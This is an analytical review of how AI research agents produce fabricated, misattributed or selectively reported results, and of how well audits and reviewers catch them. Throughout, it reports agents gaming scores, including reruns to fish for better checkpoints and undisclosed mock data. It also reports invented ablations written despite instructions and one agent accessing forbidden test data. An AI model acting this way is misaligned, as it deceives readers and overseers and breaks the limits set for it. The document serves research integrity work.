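Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, not to how easily the checker can read each agent's files. As evidence, they note that the checker certified 50 percent of the numbers annotators had traced for GPT-5.6-Sol and 49 percent for the other agents. But the researchers chose the sample so that the checker had already certified about 40 percent of the numbers in it. This pushes the agents' rates together, so the comparison is weak evidence for their explanation.

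The overall scores also suggest that the checker recognizes some agents' numbers more often than others'. If it recognized only a third of every agent's traceable numbers, even a flawless paper would score around 35 percent, but GPT-5.6-Sol scored 63 percent and GPT-6-Astra 76 percent. Their result files may have more descriptive labels. If so, their papers are easier to audit, but the gap in correct reporting is smaller than the gap in the table.

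Claude Opus 5.5 is the exception. It failed only 14 percent of the judge's traceability criteria, but the checker certified only 14 percent of its numbers, about the same share as for agents that did badly on both measures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge mainly checks headline results. The judge has about 2.4 traceability criteria per submission, while a paper by Claude Opus 5.5 contains about 150 numbers. The headline results may be right even if many of the other numbers are hard to trace.

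The checker may also be underrating this agent. Only 1 percent of its numbers are missing from the result files, which is close to the figure for the OpenAI agents and well below those for the other six. When the researchers checked 14 of its uncertified numbers by hand, they found some that were traceable but sat in sentences crowded with other numbers, and others that the agent had calculated while writing and that were not in any file. Fourteen numbers are too few to show which problem is more common, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

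### What a misplaced number says about intent

Intent does not reliably separate fabrication from misattribution. An agent can invent a number without meaning to deceive, by putting a placeholder in a table and forgetting to replace it. It can also deliberately choose a real number that makes its method look better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they describe fabrication as a question of intent and misattribution as a question of record-keeping.

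The US rules on research misconduct, which apply to people, cover both invented numbers and real numbers in the wrong place. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines fabrication as making up results, and falsification as changing or omitting results so that the record is inaccurate. A researcher who knowingly credited a baseline's score to a new method would be falsifying results, even though the score was real. Honest error isn't misconduct, but it can look like it, according to guidance from the Office of Research Integrity (2025), the federal agency that oversees such cases, so a wrong number in a table isn't enough to tell whether the error was intentional.

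Misconduct can also be reckless. In later guidance, the Office of Research Integrity (2026) defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The closest parallel in the benchmark is the lenient self-checking that Lee and colleagues described. Every number had to be traceable to the logs, yet many agents accepted checks that could not establish this. A human researcher who did the same might be found reckless. It is unclear whether a language model can be indifferent to a risk in the relevant sense, and the audits do not address this.

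The direction of the errors would be useful evidence, because random copying mistakes should hurt the agent's method about as often as they help it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not report how often the errors were favorable, and their examples are mixed. Claiming 400 epochs instead of 320, or ten seeds instead of nine, makes the work look more thorough. Crediting the new method with the fidelity of an unconstrained baseline could hide any fidelity lost to the constraint. But if the learned encoder worked better than raw input, reporting the encoder's error as the control's would make the control look too good and weaken the paper's case.

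Even if errors clearly tended to be favorable, that would not prove intent, as research on human authors shows. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used software to recompute over 250,000 *p*-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. About half of the papers with such *p*-values had at least one that did not match the other statistics reported with it. One paper in eight had an error that may have changed the conclusion. These serious errors were more common among results reported as significant. Nuijten and colleagues consider a systematic bias possible, but it could arise without deceit if researchers double-check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones.

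Transcripts are better evidence because they can show what an agent recognized before it wrote the paper. In the InnovationEval test, Owen and Bye found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. The transcripts show that both agents recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its paper mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6-Sol's did not mention them.

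This is selective reporting of scores that all came from real runs. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. But the transcripts show that the agents noticed the problem, which makes this stronger evidence of misconduct than an invented number of unknown origin.

Traceable numbers don't guarantee an honest paper either. GPT-6-Astra has the best record in the table above, but in a later InnovationEval run it based its method on a partial copy of the published technique it was supposed to match. Its paper did not mention the technique, although the model had searched the code for the technique's name.

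Careless reporting is the most likely explanation for many of the 47 wrong-source numbers, since mixing up runs or conditions doesn't require a motive. Researchers could test this further using the full transcripts that the benchmark's release includes for some agents. They could find where an agent wrote the wrong number, then check which file it had just read and whether it had seen the correct value.

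### Why the finding may not apply to older systems

Invented material was much more common in the papers that Chen and colleagues audited for FABSCORE. Of the 1,479 results that FABSCORE classed as fabricated, 1,174 had a problem with the experimental procedure. A language model sorted these by cause and attributed 45 percent to simulated or hardcoded values. Another 99 results had a problem with the data, and in 65 percent of those, the code used synthetic or mock data instead of the real data described in the paper. Together, these two causes account for roughly 590 of the fabricated results, or 40 percent.

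An agent can misplace real numbers only if it has some. The agents in the benchmark started with data and code, so they usually had real results to report, but an agent whose dataset fails to download may have none.

An experiment with an earlier system supports this explanation. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found that when an automated reviewer asked for more ablation studies, the writing agent often made them up, and its review scores improved. Even when explicitly told not to invent data, the agent tended to fabricate results unless it also received enough information about the real experiments.

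The method that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used would also miss most stand-ins. The saved value matches the paper, so an annotator would label it as traceable and the checker would probably certify it. This is less of a concern in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, where the judge also examined the code and rarely found hardcoded values. In an audit of a system that often uses stand-ins, checking traceability alone could find no problem with fabricated results.

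## Which stage of the pipeline introduces the false results?

In about four out of five fabricated results in Chen and colleagues' audit, the experiment in the code did not match the one in the paper. FABSCORE compares only the finished paper with its code and files, so it can show where they conflict but not which stage caused the conflict. If a paper describes a method that the code lacks, the coding agent may have dropped the method, or the writing model may have described the wrong one. Other researchers have examined individual stages more closely, which helps separate these explanations.

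### Data and code

Chen and colleagues divided the 1,479 fabricated results into three types, and a language model then sorted each type by cause.

| Conflict | Results | Leading cause | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 99 | Mock data in place of the real data (64.6%) | Wrong or nonexistent dataset name (21.2%); reported data values that conflict with the data files (14.1%) |
| Experiment | 1,174 | Simulated or hardcoded values in place of part of the experiment (44.6%) | Wrong formula or metric (24.0%); steps that differ from the description (18.8%) |
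| Result | 206 | A number that conflicts with the stored logs (85.9%) | A number that conflicts with a fresh run (10.2%); an impossible value (2.9%) |

The percentages are shares within each type. The 44.6 percent therefore represents about 524 results, while the 85.9 percent represents only 177.

Mock data and hardcoded values clearly come from the coding stage, but some of the other causes are harder to trace to one stage. A nonexistent dataset may already have been in the plan, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems name such datasets because they cannot search the web. When the steps in the code differ from the description (about 220 results), either the coding agent or the writing model could be responsible. A wrong formula (about 280 results) is a coding error, but it may be unintentional.

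The 206 result conflicts may understate the writing stage's share, because FABSCORE counts a claim with several faults only under the earliest one. Suppose the code for the hypothetical bird classifier generated fake photographs and scored 0.71 on them, while the paper reported 0.87 on real ones. The coding agent replaced the data and the writing model changed the number, but FABSCORE would record only a data conflict.

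Labelling errors have the opposite effect and make the experiment count too low. Human experts checked 144 of FABSCORE's fabrication verdicts and disagreed with 25. In 18 of those, or 12.5 percent of the sample, FABSCORE had attributed the conflict to the reported number when the fault was in the experiment. Result conflicts make up only 14 percent of the full set, so correcting this error everywhere could remove most of them. However, the sample covered only 30 papers, and the mistakes may have come from just a few. Neither problem undermines the finding that most of the conflicts involve the experiment, since correcting the labels would raise that count, and the priority rule hides some writing faults but does not create coding faults.

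The mix of faults varies by source. This table gives each type as a share of all the results that FABSCORE checked.

| Source | Data | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 0% | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| MLR-Agent | 13.6% | 34.5% | 2.8% |
| FARS | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 0.2% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1.7% | 47.7% | 4.2% |

Across systems, experiment conflicts range from none to nearly half of all results, while result conflicts vary much less. More than nine in ten of MLR-Agent's fabricated results involve the data or the experiment. Nearly two-fifths of The AI Scientist's fabricated results are wrong numbers. FARS has only about five fabricated results, all of them wrong numbers.

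Code can also produce a misleading result that the paper reports accurately. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes a system that tries to improve a published method, starting from the original paper and code. One task was to distinguish familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The test program processed the images in batches that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar. The coding agent often wrote code that adjusted each image's score using statistics for the whole batch, which revealed which type the batch contained. This made the improvement invalid, but an auditor who only compared the paper with the code and logs could find no discrepancy.

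### From the plan to the code

Agents sometimes replace a planned experiment after a crash, but also when it is merely slow or complicated. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take an idea to a finished machine learning paper. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans, evaluation and outline, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, all partly because of what the paper calls implementation drift. When the coding agent ran into difficulty, it moved from the planned method toward a simpler and more familiar one.

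One plan was to train a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions, together with a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. After an hour, training had completed less than 1 percent of the required steps, and the runs were hitting the cloud service's time limits. Claude Code treated the delay as an error to fix and rewrote the program to replace the tree search with actor-critic learning, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another rates them. The method kept the name "Stochastic-DTS", in which DTS stands for differentiable tree search. An evaluation agent called the name a misnomer.

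In another attempt, the plan was to train a world model to reproduce how a vision-language model perceives a scene, instead of every pixel. Claude Code first had to rebuild an existing system as a baseline, but it mistakenly fed the baseline zeros instead of rewards. Another line of code stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the network that was supposed to learn from it. The baseline performed 95 percent below published benchmarks, so the comparison was meaningless. The agent still reported that it had validated the hypothesis, because the new method matched the baseline. Trehan and Chopra trace such false successes to evaluations that rely on summary reports instead of raw logs.

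None of the three failed attempts led to a paper, so they show how drift happens but not how often it reaches readers. The fourth attempt originally aimed to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, by measuring how much the model's answers vary. When the method failed, an agent changed the project into a study of the failure, and Agents4Science accepted the resulting paper. The project moved far from its original plan, but this misled no one because the paper changed too.

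Zhang and colleagues inspected 117 papers by three coding agents, which gives a rough estimate of how often a plan mismatch occurs, meaning that an experiment leaves out components of the original idea. The rate ranged from 18 to 33 percent across the agents, and Claude Code had the lowest. Codex's rate was therefore at least 18 percent, but only 5 percent of its papers conflicted with their own artifacts. In most of the cases where Codex dropped part of the plan, it seems to have described the reduced experiment accurately.

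In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift at three points in the pipeline. Their system, XCIENTIST, keeps records that link each idea to its sources, code and experiments. They define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim the system accepts as supported and the evidence behind it. A change of plan doesn't count if the system also updates the claim.

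XCIENTIST tried to improve a traffic forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions. The first version XCIENTIST produced replaced the model instead, and performed worse. If XCIENTIST had reported that score as a test of the corrections, its claim would not have matched the experiment it ran. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the corrections.

Wang and colleagues report drift rates of 3.6 to 16.7 percent for XCIENTIST, depending on the research task and the link in question, and 10 to 100 percent for three other systems. These are not rates of false claims, because the formula also counts every claim that the auditors could not verify:

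drift rate = (mismatched claims + unverifiable claims) / all claims

Adding up the published counts across the three research tasks separates the two parts.

| Link | XCIENTIST: mismatched | XCIENTIST: unverifiable | Other systems: mismatched | Other systems: unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources to idea | 1 of 103 | 12 of 103 | 6 of 59 | 34 of 59 |
| Idea to code | 1 of 122 | 7 of 122 | 2 of 114 | 86 of 114 |
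| Experiments to claim | 1 of 137 | 7 of 137 | 6 of 171 | 52 of 171 |

The confirmed mismatches are too few to show which step fails most often. In the other systems, the step from idea to code was the hardest to check, and three-quarters of the claims there were unverifiable.

Many of the unverifiable claims turned out to be sound when Wang and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra search more widely for evidence. For the other three systems, it found support for 113 of the 172 claims and mismatches in 34. For XCIENTIST, it found support for 22 of 26 and one mismatch. People then reviewed 20 selected verdicts from the audit and changed six, all to "supported".

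XCIENTIST still did better after the wider search, but its own developers measured the results. They also judged each system on its own claims and whatever records were available, which favors a system designed to keep those records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not estimates of how often claims drift across independent research runs.

### Choosing which runs to report

A system that runs many experiments has to choose which ones to pursue, and its choices can mislead readers even if every number is real. Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and the from-scratch version of The AI Scientist for four such pitfalls. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. The system has to develop a program that learns from examples a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of colored shapes.

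| Pitfall | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets in random order, with the best known score for each, and ask for four | Took the first four on the list in 82% of 945 choices | Made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels, against 18% when no scores were shown |
| Leaking test data into training | Flip 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that an honest score should not be much above 80% or 70% | No leak in 20 runs, but two used partial or synthetic data | No leak in 20 runs, but five used partial or synthetic data |
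| Reporting only the flattering metric | Define two equally valid metrics and add errors that lower one of them | Followed the order of the metrics in the prompt, not the scores | Often reported both, but reported neither in 16 of 40 runs |
| Selecting runs by test score | Show five candidate runs, then reverse their test scores so that the best becomes the worst | Picked the run with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after | 82% before and 31.5% after |

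Only selecting runs by test score counts as selective reporting as defined here, because researchers are supposed to choose between runs using separate validation data. The AI Scientist never picked the run with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but did so 49 percent of the time after it. The reversal created unrealistic combinations of scores, so the experiment shows that test scores influence the choice but doesn't measure how much this inflates results in practice.

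In these tests, the systems chose easy benchmarks before they had any results, so the bias entered at the design stage. The metric test could have revealed selective reporting but did not. When the prompt listed the shape-based metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where the other metric gave a better result.

Luo and colleagues designed the leakage test to detect whether systems had looked at the test labels, but it uncovered fabricated results. With 30 percent of the test labels flipped, accuracy should not have exceeded about 70 percent, yet two runs by The AI Scientist reported 97.5 and 100 percent. The system had replaced the provided datasets with smaller or synthetic ones, and had not looked at the test labels. Agent Laboratory also replaced datasets and did not disclose this in either of its two papers. The AI Scientist sometimes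 did not disclose it either.

The real data were already on the machine and the prompt included a script to load them, so a failed download cannot explain these substitutions. According to its log, Agent Laboratory used a synthetic dataset for faster training or prototyping, but the paper presented the prototype's score as a real result.

### Writing the paper

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* gives the clearest evidence that results are invented at the writing stage, because the system's design rules out most earlier causes. The coding agent writes the scripts but is not allowed to run them. The surrounding software runs them and marks any script that doesn't produce a results file as faulty. The writing agent then receives summaries of the completed experiments, and the software converts the ablation results into finished tables. According to the developers, these tables greatly reduced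 copying errors.

The developers generated six papers from each of three published ones, chose the best of each six and compared the chosen papers with the code and results. They found descriptions of experiments that nobody had run, even though the writing agent had explicit instructions not to include nonexistent results. They cite passages from two of the three chosen papers. The inventions were absent from the main results and tended to appear in ablations and supporting analyses, where a reader is less likely to notice them. The developers chose the papers partly for quality, so the unselected ones may have contained more.

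Automated review feedback prompted some inventions during development, when the writing agent made up ablations that a reviewer had asked for. The system revised each draft in three rounds, which included comments from reviewers running on GPT-4o. The developers do not trace the invented passages in the final papers to particular comments, so those passages could also date from the first draft. Comparing the drafts from before and after each review would show when they were added.

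The writing agent also made mistakes about real work. One paper described a processing step that existed in the code but was switched off. The developers blame this on the code being hard to follow after the many changes the coding agent had made while trying to beat the baseline. The misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced may also arise at the writing stage.

In FARS, one agent decides which claims the experiments can support before another writes the prose. Tang and colleagues say this is meant to stop the system from adding claims opportunistically as it writes.

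### Comparing the stages

The coding stage is the largest source of fabricated results in the audited papers, but this depends heavily on the system. When an agent has to find data and build an experiment from scratch, most of the problems start at the coding stage. When it starts with data and working code, it fabricates fewer results, and wrong numbers and inaccurate descriptions make up a larger share of the remaining problems.

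A substitution in the code becomes a false result only if the paper doesn't disclose it. In Luo and colleagues' leakage test, one sentence about the synthetic data would have made the result weak but honest instead of fabricated. The writing model can add that sentence only if it has information about the substitution. Researchers could measure the writing stage's contribution by giving several writing models the same completed experiments, with and without the full code and logs, and counting the false statements in each paper.

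Auditors need different records to catch the faults of each stage. Shen and colleagues list eight kinds of inconsistency. Seven of them, including hardcoded results, missing methods and fabricated datasets, are visible from reading the code and paper. The eighth, a fresh run that fails or falls far short of the reported result, requires running the code. To catch selective reporting, auditors also need the logs of the runs that the paper left out.

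| Stage | Typical fault | Evidence | Would code or logs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From plan to code | A simpler method under the planned method's name | Trehan and Chopra: drift in three of four attempts. Zhang and colleagues: missing components in 18–33% of each agent's papers | The code would. The logs may look normal. |
| Data and code | Mock data; simulated or hardcoded values | Chen and colleagues: 1,273 of 1,479 fabricated results, including some that may come from planning or writing | The code would. The logs may match the paper. |
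| Choice of runs | Reporting the run with the best test score | Luo and colleagues: both systems changed their choices when test scores changed | The logs would, if they cover every run. |
| Writing | Wrong numbers; ablations that nobody ran | Chen and colleagues: 206 of 1,479. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*: invented experiments despite a ban | Logs and result files would expose a wrong number. An ablation that nobody ran would have no log. |

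## Do reviewers notice?

Code and logs would expose most of the faults described so far, but reviewers often judge a paper without them. According to Luo and colleagues, journals and conferences mainly evaluate the manuscript and only occasionally the code, while AI reviewing systems look only at the manuscript. Reviewers who see only the manuscript miss most unsupported results and mainly catch those that make a paper contradict itself or look implausible.

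### What AI reviewers flagged at Agents4Science

The same Agents4Science conference papers went through both AI review and FABSCORE, so the two can be compared directly. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the review process. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6, using the NeurIPS conference guidelines. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organizers accepted 48.

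Chen and colleagues took the 38 papers in which FABSCORE had detected fabricated results, under its broad definition of fabrication. A language model then checked whether the AI reviewers had raised a concern about each fabricated result.

| Conflict between paper and artifacts | Results detected by FABSCORE | Also flagged by an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 14 (51.9%) |
| Experiment | 883 | 90 (10.2%) |
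| Result | 117 | 38 (32.5%) |
| All | 1,027 | 142 (13.8%) |

The AI reviewers did worst on the most common type, in which the code differs from the experiment described in the paper. This is unsurprising, since such a paper can still be internally consistent. The higher figure for data is based on only 27 results, which may come from a handful of papers.

The 142 flagged results appear in 49 reviews. In 31 of these (63.3 percent), the reviewer noticed a contradiction within the paper, and in only two (4.1 percent), the reviewer noticed a mismatch between the paper and the code. In the other 16, the reviewer objected to implausible mathematics or a lack of quantitative evidence. In one example of a contradiction from Bianchi and colleagues, an AI reviewer noticed that a paper reported an R² of 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. In another submission, all three reviewers noticed that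 the abstract did not match the rest of the paper.

The 13.8 percent figure is a rate per claim, and it may understate how useful the reviewers were to an editor, who needs only one good warning per paper. The 38 papers had three AI reviewers each, so they should have received 114 reviews. Of these, 49 (43 percent) raised a concern about at least one of the detected results, and those 49 must cover at least 17 of the papers. However, Chen and colleagues counted any concern about a result, and a reviewer can doubt a number without suspecting that it was invented. The figures also leave out any problems that the reviewers found and FABSCORE missed.

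### What people notice in the text

Chen and colleagues did not compare FABSCORE with the conference's human reviews, so there is no comparable figure for human reviewers. One case from Bianchi and colleagues shows that an expert can sometimes infer missing experiments from the text. Gemini called a paper about imitating human writing "technically flawless". The human reviewer noticed that the analysis did not cover all three datasets, and suspected that the authors either had not finished the experiments or had shown only the positive results.

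Gemini was generally the most lenient of the three AI reviewers. Its scores differed from the human experts' by 2.73 points on average, on a scale five points wide, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude.

In *MLR-Bench*, most of Claude Code's experiments relied on synthetic or placeholder data. Ten experienced conference reviewers assessed the papers, two per paper, and often recognized values that made no sense. One reviewer objected that random sampling should score close to 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. The benchmark's LLM judge, which also read the code and execution logs, found more cases.

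This was not a controlled comparison, because the people and the judge differed in more than what they read. But the result is consistent with the limits of reading only the paper. If simulated results for the hypothetical bird classifier showed an accuracy of 0.65 for random guessing, a reader could tell that something was wrong, but a simulated accuracy of 0.87 for a trained classifier would look plausible.

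The judge and the people differed much less in their soundness scores than in their detection of fabricated results. The judge's average score was 3.73 out of 10, and the people's was 4.42. A low score does not show that a reviewer noticed the fabrication, because the reviewer may have marked the paper down for weak evidence without realizing that the evidence does not exist.

### The same auditor with and without the records

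Luo and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which logs and code raised a language model's accuracy at detecting methodological flaws from 51 to 74 percent. The same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 200 projects for each of four flaws, and half of the projects were flawed.

| Flaw | Caught, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper only | False alarms, with logs and code |
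|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaking test data into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selecting runs by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

When the model saw only the paper, it flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones. Adding the records helped it most in detecting leakage, which is visible in the code that splits the data. For selective reporting, the records doubled the share of cases it caught but did not reduce false alarms.

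A false alarm rate of 30 percent would be a serious problem at a conference where flawed papers are less common than in the test. If 10 of 100 papers had a particular flaw, the model would catch about eight of them but also flag 27 of the 90 sound papers, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right. In the test, the model's instructions also named the flaw to look for, and none of the four flaws was an invented number.

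The more recent *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested false claims directly. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that saves a checkpoint of every step, and its audit agents can search those records. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

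They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims that the auditor finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. A perfect auditor scores 1. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 when it had the records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. Without the records, the auditor scored 0.268, which means it found at most about eight of the 25 altered claims.

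Such an auditor may catch fewer unsupported results than the near-perfect score suggests, because the researchers altered the claims after the work was finished and the correct values were still in the records. When a simulation stands in for a real experiment, the records contain no correct value to find. Queen and colleagues also developed the system they were testing, and they caution that the scores measure error detection in the records, not scientific correctness.

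*AstaBench* (2025) provides evidence from errors that nobody planted. Zhang and colleagues report a conflict between the paper and the artifacts in 16 percent of assessments. In those cases, a grader who read only the paper could have passed the step. People checked a separate sample of 50 scores and judged 92 percent correct, so the automated grader makes some mistakes, but probably too few to explain all the conflicts.

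### The code audits at Agents4Science

The organizers of Agents4Science also had Claude Code audit the submitted code, apparently separately from the reviews. It examined whether the code was complete, whether the results looked genuinely computed, whether the implementation matched the paper and whether the program could run. The public list of papers, *Paper Submissions*, has a column for the audit result alongside each paper's status and review scores.

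One submission rated critical, on using a language model to discover catalysts, reported that 82 percent of the proposed materials met a stability threshold of 0.05 electronvolts. In Agents4Science's audit, Claude Code found that the program did not calculate stability. One function instead drew a random value between 0 and 0.2, which would put about a quarter of materials under the threshold. Another mock calculation would put about half under it, so neither explains the reported 82 percent.

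The paper also claimed more than 250 candidate materials from GPT-4, but the program returned three hardcoded ones when it had no access key for the model. The auditor left open whether the results came from other code, manual calculation or fabrication, and recommended asking the authors for the original output files and records of their model use.

The auditor could be too lenient as well as too strict. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for a study of green office investments rates the code "high", the second-worst rating. The program was supposed to evaluate a trained neural network, but it skipped the first two of the network's three layers. Claude Code concluded that this would produce wrong results but that the underlying research was probably valid.

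A worse problem is that the network's last layer expects 64 inputs but the program passed it the original 14, so the multiplication should fail with an error. If so, the submitted script could not have produced any evaluation results, and the paper's numbers must have come from a different version of the code or from no run at all.

In Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for another submission, Claude Code noticed that all the simulated agents in two experimental groups had given the same final creativity score, 4.0. It accepted the results as genuine, partly because the control group showed "realistic variation", with a mean of 3.975 and a standard deviation of 0.158. Thirty-nine agents answering 4 and one answering 3 would give those figures. A single different answer is weak evidence that the results are genuine, though they may well be, since language models often give identical answers.

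It is unclear whether the code audits affected any decisions. Bianchi and colleagues write that the organizers chose papers by combining the AI and human reviews, and they do not mention the audits among their additional checks. By contrast, they report that an automated search flagged possible nonexistent references in 142 of the 253 submissions, and that the organizers posted public notices of concern. The organizers also scanned for attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers and accepted neither of the two papers they caught. FABSCORE found at least one unsupported result in 16 of the 27 accepted papers that came with code.

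### Missing records and too little time to read them

An auditor can check only what the authors supply. When Claude Code audited a paper on simulated societies of agents for Agents4Science, it found what looked like working code but no experimental data, and rated the submission a medium risk. Across the accepted papers that Chen and colleagues examined, about two-thirds of the results were unverifiable. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that does not appear in the logs.

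Complete records can still be hard to use. Queen and colleagues repeated their test with altered claims from two other systems, and the auditors did worse, even though they had those systems' records. In the files of Kosmos, another AI scientist system, the dataset summary referred to a separate output for the share of stars with data from one color filter. Only three of six auditors noticed that the report gave this share as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3 percent.

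For an ordinary coding agent, the researchers removed a warning that the same data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

Some auditors also lack the necessary skill. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents assess whether social science research is reproducible. The best of three existing agents was right in only 21.4 percent of cases. The researchers then built an agent whose accuracy was 71 percent higher, but still only about 37 percent. Newer models may do better, but a conference that collects code and logs still needs to test whether its auditor can interpret them.

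For people, the problem is a lack of time. In another experiment, Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations and gave eight people an hour each to find them. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and an audit agent that could search them.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
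|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people who had only the paper and code found one planted error between them. Eight participants are very few, but the gap is large, and it suggests that attaching code to a submission does little on its own to help a reviewer who has an hour. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the checkpoints from that of the audit agent. Findings that matched no planted error may still have been right, since the paper may have had other faults.

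Participants also corrected the audit agent. In one session, the agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent withdrew its objection because the two numbers measured different things.

An audit agent also helped uncover a real violation in the protein project. The researchers had told DiscoveryAgent not to access the test data, but it downloaded some. The audit agent traced a set of saved predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it had happened. The researchers then restored the checkpoint from the end of the fifth round, blocked further downloads of the data and reran the later rounds.

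## How far can the measured rates be trusted?

Published rates range from 0.4 percent of individual results in FARS papers to the 84 percent of submissions that failed the integrity check in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. Some of this range reflects real differences between systems. When three coding agents worked from the same instructions and the same two researchers checked their papers, the share of papers that conflicted with their own artifacts ranged from 5 to 77 percent. But the studies also count different things, treat missing files differently, use checkers that differ widely in strictness, and draw on small or unusual samples. The published figures allow a rough test of how much each of these factors matters.

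### Results or papers

FABSCORE checked 6,978 results in 144 papers, or about 48 per paper. If each result independently had a 1 percent chance of being unsupported, the share of papers with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.01)^48 ≈ 38 percent

Two studies of the same papers could therefore report rates of 1 percent and 38 percent, and both would be right.

In practice, faults are not independent, because the results in a paper share code and data. The published figures show how strongly faults cluster. The third column below gives the formula's result for each source's claim-level rate and average number of results. The last column gives the number of independent results per paper that would produce the observed rate.

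| Source | Results per paper | Papers affected if faults were independent | Papers actually affected | Equivalent number of independent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 45 | 16% | 10% | about 27 |
| The AI Scientist | 42 | over 99% | 43% | 4 |
| MLR-Agent | 18 | over 99% | 50% | 1 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 90 | over 99% | 59% | 7 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 51 | over 99% | 81% | 2 |

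MLR-Agent's claim-level and paper-level rates are almost the same, as they would be if each paper had a single result. For FARS, the paper-level rate is about 25 times the claim-level rate. The choice between counting claims and counting papers therefore matters most for the systems with the fewest faults, and no fixed formula converts one rate into the other.

Lee and colleagues' benchmark has a similar gap between failure rates. Its official judge failed 20 percent of the individual integrity criteria but 84 percent of the submissions.

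### What to do with missing evidence

The studies differ in how they treat missing evidence. Under FABSCORE, results whose logs are missing are unverifiable and don't count as fabricated. Shen and colleagues exclude repositories they cannot assess. Lee and colleagues define integrity as having no fabrication and no unverifiable claims, so missing logs for one table can fail the whole submission in their benchmark.

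The next table shows how much this choice changes the fabrication rate in FABSCORE, with the unverifiable results counted as sound, left out, or all counted as fabricated.

| Source | Unverifiable | Rate if they are sound | Rate without them | Rate if they are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| The AI Scientist | 3.6% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 17.5% |
| MLR-Agent | 7.4% | 50.9% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
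| Agents4Science, accepted | 68.5% | 11.7% | 37.1% | 80.2% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 16.5% | 53.6% | 64.2% | 70.1% |
| All 144 papers | 28.8% | 21.2% | 29.8% | 50.0% |

The ranges for the three automated systems do not overlap, so missing evidence cannot change their order or explain the differences between them. The comparison between accepted and rejected conference papers is much weaker, because the rate for accepted papers could be anywhere from 12 to 80 percent and might even be higher than the rate for rejected papers.

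Both of the usual denominators can bias the measured fabrication rate. Dividing by all results favors authors who release less, because deleting a script can turn a fabricated result into an unverifiable one. It also undercounts experiments that were never run. If a paper describes an experiment for which nobody wrote any code, FABSCORE's instructions require the verdict "no code files" or "insufficient evidence", so an entirely invented experiment may not count as fabrication.

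Dividing by the number of verifiable results assumes that the unverifiable ones are similar, which is also unlikely. A single hardcoded score can refute a result, but confirming one takes more evidence. For a figure, the agent must find the underlying data as well as the image. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that long-running experiments are hard to repeat within practical limits. Genuine long-running experiments may therefore be excluded more often than faked ones, which would raise the measured rate.

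The same calculation for AutoSOTA gives an even wider range. Shen and colleagues' rate of 29 percent covers only the 96 repositories they could assess. Across all 188, the rate would be 15 percent if every excluded repository were sound and 64 percent if none were.

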